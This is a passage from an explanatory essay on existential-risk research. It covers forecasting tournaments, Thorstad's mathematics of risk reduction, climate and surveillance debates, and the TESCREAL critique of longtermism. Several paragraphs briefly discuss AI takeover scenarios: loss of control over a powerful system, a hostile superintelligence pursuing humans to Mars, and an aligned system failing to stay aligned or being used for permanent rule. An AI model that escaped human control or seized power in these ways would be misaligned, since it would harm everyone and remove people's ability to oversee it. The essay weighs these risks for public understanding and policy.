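| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about the same |

The experts and superforecasters agreed in the last row, where a record exists, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Their estimates differed by a factor of seven or eight where there was no record. The superforecasters also ranked the dangers differently from Ord. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord rates the existential risk from engineered pandemics at more than thirty times that from nuclear war.

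Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

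Both columns may be unreliable. The experts were volunteers, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup (against 9% of the superforecasters), and roughly half dropped out before the end. People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. When the institute asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but nobody has measured how much less.

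A follow-up brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours each, the participants understood one another's arguments, but their estimates had barely changed. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, and expected the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of AI disasters, which included the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%.

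### What the missed AI forecasts show

Events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

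A benchmark tests only the first step in the argument for extinction, so the experts could be right about benchmarks and wrong about extinction. For AI to cause extinction, developers must build a sufficiently powerful system, someone must lose control of it or misuse it, and every attempt to stop it must fail. The missed forecasts are a good reason to raise any estimate that relied on slow progress. When the superforecasters were told to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their extinction figure, though only to about 1%. Faster progress also makes it more likely that the disasters sceptics expected in later centuries will happen in this one. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could keep control of such systems, and the institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

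In a later survey of a different panel, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts, at least on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on responses from April and May 2026, defines such AI as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. If so, the experts expected it by 2050 and the superforecasters by 2047. The survey did not ask about extinction.

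### Climate change and the dispute over method

Ord and the tournament both give each danger its own number. Critics of this method most often point to climate change.

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think warming alone is very unlikely to end humanity. Only extreme warming would pose that risk, and Ord gives two reasons for thinking it less likely now than in 2020. Emissions are no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

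Luke Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, reply that the worst cases of warming remain "dangerously unexplored", and that warming may do its greatest damage by making other threats worse. If harvests failed because of warming and this drove two nuclear-armed states into war, a table that lists each catastrophe under its final cause would count the deaths under nuclear weapons.

By Ord's figures, if climate change made pandemics and nuclear war 3% more likely to end in existential catastrophe, that would add about 1 in 1,000 to the total risk, as much as his whole estimate for climate change.

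Defenders of the separate estimates can answer that nobody has shown the increase to be 3%, or any other number. Almost anything can contribute to a war, and without some idea of the size of the effect, a donor cannot compare climate policy with work on pathogens. Ord does discuss "risk factors", which raise the chance of other catastrophes without causing one directly, so the two sides differ more in emphasis than in principle. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds a direct path from environmental damage to extinction implausible, but he also notes that extreme outcomes cannot be ruled out. In one model, very high carbon dioxide breaks up low-lying clouds and adds another 8°C of warming, although the modellers stress the uncertainty. The evidence is fairly reassuring about whether climate change could cause extinction directly, but there is hardly any answer yet to how much it raises the risk of other catastrophes,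 which is the question that bears on policy.

Cremades and others take the broader approach in their ranked list of fifteen threats, published in *One Earth*. The list covers disasters that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food and government. Many of these threats, including extreme heat, changes in the ocean and the destruction of trading hubs, would harm the food supply. Weak institutions make every other threat on the list worse. Cremades and others conclude that strengthening a few shared supports would protect against many dangers at once. This advice is useful to planners, but a ranking by expert scores cannot show whether the first threat is twice or a thousand times as dangerous as the tenth.

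### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that high estimates of existential risk usually make reducing it less valuable, even though they seem to make it more valuable. He accepts most of his opponents' ethics for the sake of argument.

He starts with a simple model that Ord used. Each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r and the first two with probability (1 − r)². The expected value of the future is the sum v × (1 − r) + v × (1 − r)² + …, which comes to v × (1 − r) ÷ r. If r is 1/6, the future is worth 5v, the value of five centuries that humanity survives.

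Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v ÷ r, which includes this century and everything expected afterwards. The gain is the product of the two, f × v, because r cancels out. Cutting a risk of 1/6 by a tenth would therefore add a tenth of the value of one century, and removing this century's risk entirely would add the value of one century.

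Halving a 20% risk is thus worth no more than halving a 2% risk. If projects cut risk by a fixed number of percentage points, they are worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%. This is because people saved from this century's dangers must still face the next century's.

Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous. If the value of each century grows as the square of time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only 4.5v. If a project could somehow cut the risk by 10% in every century to come, the gain would be five-ninths of v.

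The astronomical case still holds if risk is high now but will drop to a very low level once humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad, following Carl Sagan, calls this hypothesis the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 1/6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, so the same 10% cut, which raises the chance of survival by 1/60, adds about 167v.

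That result depends heavily on how far and how soon the risk falls. If it falls only to 1 in 100, the gain is 1.7v. If it falls to 1 in 10,000, but only after twenty centuries at 1 in 6, the gain is about 5v. Even 167 centuries is far below the figures in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which also depend on humanity settling the stars.

### Is this a time of perils?

The usual argument for the hypothesis is that people have acquired the power to destroy themselves faster than they have learned to control that power, but can catch up. Ord expects progress over decades towards "existential security", a state in which treaties, institutions and moral norms keep the risk low. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, or expect settlements on other planets to survive whatever happens to Earth.

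None of these protections would easily reduce existential risk to 1 in 10,000 a century. At that rate humanity would last a million years on average, so the protections would have to work for far longer than any institution has existed, including against technologies nobody has invented yet. Spending more reduces the risk only if someone knows which measures work. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid strike on Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could follow the colonists there.

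Many of the people who fear AI most also expect it to end the danger if developers can align a superintelligent system, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. Such a system could detect a dangerous pathogen or a secret weapons programme early, settle disputes before they became wars, and keep watch for as long as necessary. It would not have to persuade each new generation to continue the work, as a treaty organisation would.

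A powerful, aligned AI system is the best candidate for a fall in risk that is both steep and soon, because one invention would deal with many dangers. But the system would have to stay aligned as it changed, and prevail over rivals built by less careful people. Whoever controlled it might also use its powers to rule permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A world with several competing systems might avoid this but remain dangerous. All of these claims rest on arguments rather than a track record, because no such system exists yet.

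Thorstad's critics say that they do not need to prove any of this. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that his conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that risk will ever fall to nearly zero. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance to the favourable scenario above, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 1/6, should value the 10% cut at about 17v. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

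This reply is a good one, because it is hard to justify near-certainty that people will never make themselves safe. But it makes the size of the benefit depend on the probability that they will, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. Lowering that probability from 10% to 1% also lowers the benefit almost tenfold.

### The case from people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, is enough to justify spending far more than they do on preventing catastrophes. They object to the best-known longtermist argument, which holds that the loss of future generations outweighs everything else. On that view, a state should demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens for a tiny reduction in risk, a policy they think no democracy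 could adopt.

The tournament's figures illustrate the method. American regulators value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million, and the country has about 340 million people. The superforecasters' 1% risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.13% per decade. A programme that cut this risk by a tenth for one decade would prevent some 44,000 expected deaths in the United States, worth about $440 billion. Using the experts' 6% estimate, it would be worth about $2.6 trillion. Neither sum includes people in other countries, future generations or disasters short of extinction.

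The argument's weak point is the figure of a tenth, because nobody can measure how far a given programme lowers the chance of something that has never happened. A programme that achieved a thousandth of that cut would be worth only $440 million. The argument also justifies less than longtermists want. A sealed refuge for a few thousand survivors might preserve the entire human future, but cost-benefit analysis gives it little weight because it would save hardly any of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for such projects up to the amount citizens are willing to contribute out of concern for their descendants.

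## Are the critics right about the field's values, politics and focus on AI?

Shulman and Thornley defend spending on catastrophic risk without relying on the field's most contested values. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think those values also determine which dangers the field studies and which remedies it considers. They wrote *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, while working in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. Both consider the subject vital but object to how their colleagues study it.

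### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, a mix of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. On this approach, the best future contains vast numbers of happy posthumans, and people today have an overwhelming duty to keep that future possible. They do not claim that everyone in the field believes all of this. They use the term as one might use "capitalism", which describes many countries although none fits it exactly. As evidence that the approach dominates the field, they note that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while the Copenhagen group's 2018 paper on vulnerability had 24. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2018 paper had been out for only three years.

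Few people seem to share these values. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who responded to a 2007 survey, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they think it risky to let a small group's moral theory guide decisions that affect everyone, since nobody knows which theory is right.

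Defenders commonly reply that many moral views lead to the same priorities. Ord, for example, appeals to obligations between generations and to the virtues of a civilisation. Cremer and Kemp answer that such views give reasons to prevent extinction, but no reason to think that the distant future outweighs the present. The defenders' reply therefore supports most of the field's practical work, because almost any ethics condemns a pandemic that kills everyone, but it does not support Bostrom's wider definition, under which a peaceful society without advanced technology is a disaster.

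Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's definitions are too vague for a risk assessment that other researchers could repeat. None of the definitions specifies how much potential humanity must lose, or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp find this circular, because people must know what that potential is before they can tell what threatens it. They concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, so people can agree on some threats without agreeing on an ideal. Such agreement is enough to count extinction as a threat, but it doesn't settle disputed cases such as a permanent halt to new technology.

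On method, the critics complain that the best-known books go through a list of hazards, whereas disaster researchers also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and what harm the response might do. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, the spraying might pose no catastrophic danger by itself. But if a war or a solar flare stopped it for long enough, the warming it had masked would return very quickly. A list of separate hazards misses this danger. The criticism applies better to *The Precipice* and *Superintelligence* than to the systems research of the field's third wave.

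### Can people stop a dangerous technology?

Cremer and Kemp ask why a field that blames emerging technology for most of the risk so rarely discusses stopping it. Many of its writers instead recommend "differential technological development", speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp see no reason why fine control over many linked technologies should be easier than a ban. As a precedent for bans, they point to a treaty against hostile weather modification that seems to have curtailed such research after 1976, following the United States' attempt to disrupt enemy supplies in the Vietnam War by lengthening the monsoon. They also note that the field is more willing to support bans in biology than in AI, and suspect this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments with dangerous viruses are not.

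Later events, beginning with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, have weakened this point. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, goes further and urges people to "close the gates" to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, who once looked forward to superintelligence, wants an indefinite halt. If a desire for utopia had determined the field's policy on AI, its most alarmed members would not be trying to ban the technology that was supposed to create one. It is still unclear whether a ban could work. The weather treaty is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easy case because few companies stood to make money from weather control.

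### Surveillance and the "vulnerable world"

Measures against catastrophe can themselves do great harm. Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw a black ball, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

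Bostrom describes four kinds of black ball. "Easy nukes" are weapons of mass destruction that almost anyone could make, as would be the case if a nuclear bomb needed only some glass, metal and a battery. A "safe first strike" would let a state destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. Some technologies might tempt millions of people to each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Finally, an experiment might go wrong unexpectedly, which Bostrom calls a "surprising strangelet", after a hypothetical particle.

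The case of easy nukes leads Bostrom to discuss surveillance. A few people among billions would always want to use such a weapon, so the police would have to stop them beforehand. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. "Freedom officers" would monitor the recordings and could send police or drones to stop a suspect.

Cremer and Kemp fear that the threat of extinction would give governments the strongest possible excuse for emergency powers, which governments often keep after the emergency ends. Because nuclear war could start suddenly, the US president alone has the authority to launch the country's nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They also argue that armed forces, technology companies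 and powerful states are the most likely to create a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that destroys civilization by default, and would also control the surveillance meant to prevent that destruction. Bostrom's framework also makes it harder to justify not developing such technology at all, because he counts a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom defends his argument as conditional. He does not assert that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that a surveillance system could be an instrument of tyranny. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk. The conditional claim is hard to fault, because if anyone could destroy a city from home, a state would have to monitor people's homes to prevent it. Acting on the claim in advance is much harder to justify.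 According to the box, the system might have to exist "before the technology is invented". A state that built it that early would create an immediate danger of oppression to guard against an invention that might never come.

### Citizens' assemblies and the pressure not to publish

Cremer and Kemp propose separating ethical questions about extinction and what makes a society good from research into the causes of catastrophes and extinction. Scientists could then study the causes without waiting for philosophers to agree. Ordinary citizens would deliberate in assemblies about which risks to accept, and policies would need their approval. Cremer and Kemp expect this to rule out extreme measures. They also expect it to improve judgement, citing theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more able but similar people.

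The second benefit is doubtful for existential risk. Participants in the persuasion tournament argued at length, but few changed their minds about the probabilities. Assemblies are better suited to deciding how much freedom or prosperity to give up for safety, which depends on values. Even for those decisions, elections alone are not enough. The US Patriot Act, one of Cremer and Kemp's own examples of dangerous emergency powers, became law through an elected Congress 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp could answer that this was too fast for anyone to deliberate.

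When the paper appeared, Cremer wrote that the two of them had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. It had gone through 28 versions and been read by more than 20 reviewers. By Cremer's account, senior scholars warned them privately that they could lose grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy for criticising leading effective altruists, and some of these scholars tried to prevent publication. Cremer named none of them and did not know whether their fear was justified. But people in a field that depends on so few donors may keep quiet even if no donor has ever threatened anyone.

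MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied publicly that he was sorry and would be excited to fund deep criticism of the movement and of longtermism. The offer was generous, but critics who accepted it would depend on the people they criticised. Cremer had asked for structural changes to the movement, including smaller funding bodies, open grant decisions and protection for whistle-blowers.

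### Torres, Gebru and "TESCREAL"

Cremer and Kemp want to reform the field, but Torres, who spent years in it as a longtermist, now considers longtermism dangerous. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres asks, if the goal is a paradise of astronomical value, "what exactly is off the table" for protecting it. The essay quotes Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent superhuman AI. He answered that enough people should survive to repopulate the Earth, because as long as they did, there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

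The writer Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant thought experiments and that longtermists rarely act on theirs. The people who reorganise their lives around AI risk mostly think disaster is fairly likely and fairly near, so they don't need to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future to justify doing so. Governments have also weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which Brennan doubts anyone could enforce without some threat of force.

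This is a good defence of how most longtermists behave, but Torres also asks what their reasoning would permit. Brennan admits that effective altruists refuse to follow some arguments to their conclusions, which they call "getting off the crazy train", and that few can say what principle they use to decide where to stop.

Torres's later criticism covers a much larger group. With Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to transform the world abruptly. Modern cosmists hope to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Rationalists, a community Yudkowsky founded, try to improve their reasoning and decisions. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First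 Monday* in 2024, contains Gebru and Torres's full argument. They make claims about where these movements came from and what they have caused.

Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share people and ideas and descend from eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Supporters of a second wave, which Gebru and Torres date from the 1990s, hope to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres also find old prejudices in the movements today, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Bostrom is their clearest example of the overlap. He was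 an Extropian and a founder of longtermism, his institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his 2002 paper listed "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks.

Brennan thinks the acronym has some use because people in Silicon Valley who disagree fiercely often share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as the belief that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist may fear AI and reject transhumanism. Gebru concedes part of this in the Truthdig discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, saying that the movements behind the last four letters need not be transhumanist, but that all seven share a habit of maximising some total.

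A shared ancestry also proves little about what people think now. Francis Galton founded eugenics and pioneered the statistics of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. The evidence of current prejudice is more serious, but it concerns particular people. The historical claim is sound for transhumanism and several of the field's founders, but much less accurate for the rest of the field, which includes arms-control scientists and disaster researchers who came to the subject by other routes.

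Critics claim that these beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. Torres makes a strong version of this claim in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, writing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". The best evidence comes from the early years. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind. Musk, who helped to start OpenAI, shared one of Bostrom's papers with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written". When general AI looked remote and unprofitable, people who believed in its importance could provide money that ordinary investors would have withheld.

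That doesn't explain why the race continues. Profit and national rivalry could sustain it even if every founder stopped believing in utopia. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but considers the ideology "no less integral". The AI Now Institute, which is also critical of the industry, describes general AI as a term that companies revived in the 2010s and then made central to their marketing. National rivalry is a further motive, and *Keep the Future Human* notes that an official US commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI.

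Another problem with TESCREAL is that it groups people who want to build general AI with people who want to stop it. Yudkowsky wants research halted, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Torres answers that they share a vision of the future and disagree only about how likely AI is to kill everyone. That may be true, but the shared vision cannot by itself explain why companies are building the technology, because some people who hold it want the work stopped.

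Torres has since argued, in the magazine Jacobin (2025), that many leaders in Silicon Valley want digital beings to replace biological humans, which Torres calls a preference for human extinction. The criticism does expose a real gap in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that definition, the death of the last human might not count as an existential catastrophe if digital minds filled the universe. But the criticism does not apply to campaigners such as Aguirre, who oppose superintelligence because they want humans to stay in control.

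Other scholars have extended the TESCREAL argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to argue that the humanity the AI safety movement hopes to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people. Preventing extinction would benefit them too, since extinction would kill everyone. It is harder to say whether this work hurts them now by taking attention and money away from the harms that AI already does to them.

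### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru recalls that many AI researchers used to laugh at warnings about superintelligence. In recent years, Gebru says, the people who give these warnings have moved to the forefront of AI funding and are "actually preventing me from doing my job". In their paper, Gebru and Torres add that the warnings help AI companies, which can present themselves as safeguarding humanity while they exploit workers, use huge amounts of energy and sell systems that nobody can test properly because nobody has defined what they are for.

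Critics elsewhere make similar arguments. In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* considers AI from the standpoint of the global South and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries decide that extinction matters most. It points out that misinformation was doing damage in Kenya before today's language models existed.

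Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers *Nature* with a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. By his rough count, airlines have about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he would accept no higher risk from an AI that threatened the species. Anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extremely sure they are right. Price, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, also sees no need to choose between present harms and extinction, since regulators must deal with both and today's rules will constrain later ones. His argument justifies some attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that this attention takes nothing away from work on present harms, and Price accepts that time and money are limited.

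The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

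The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, where people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

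The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they do not show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about everything at once, whereas a fixed budget cannot give more money to every problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from tests of campaign messages that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health, and that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure. If they are right, such talk probably has not distracted the public from other harms, but it has also done little to advance the field's own cause.

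Gebru's complaint is mainly about money and influence, which a survey experiment cannot measure. Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp. This took money from research on present harms only if Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded that research rather than, say, malaria nets. The trade-off is more direct for a government research agency with a fixed AI budget or a parliamentary committee with time for only a few hearings. Lawmakers do not always give priority to extinction risk. A House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.
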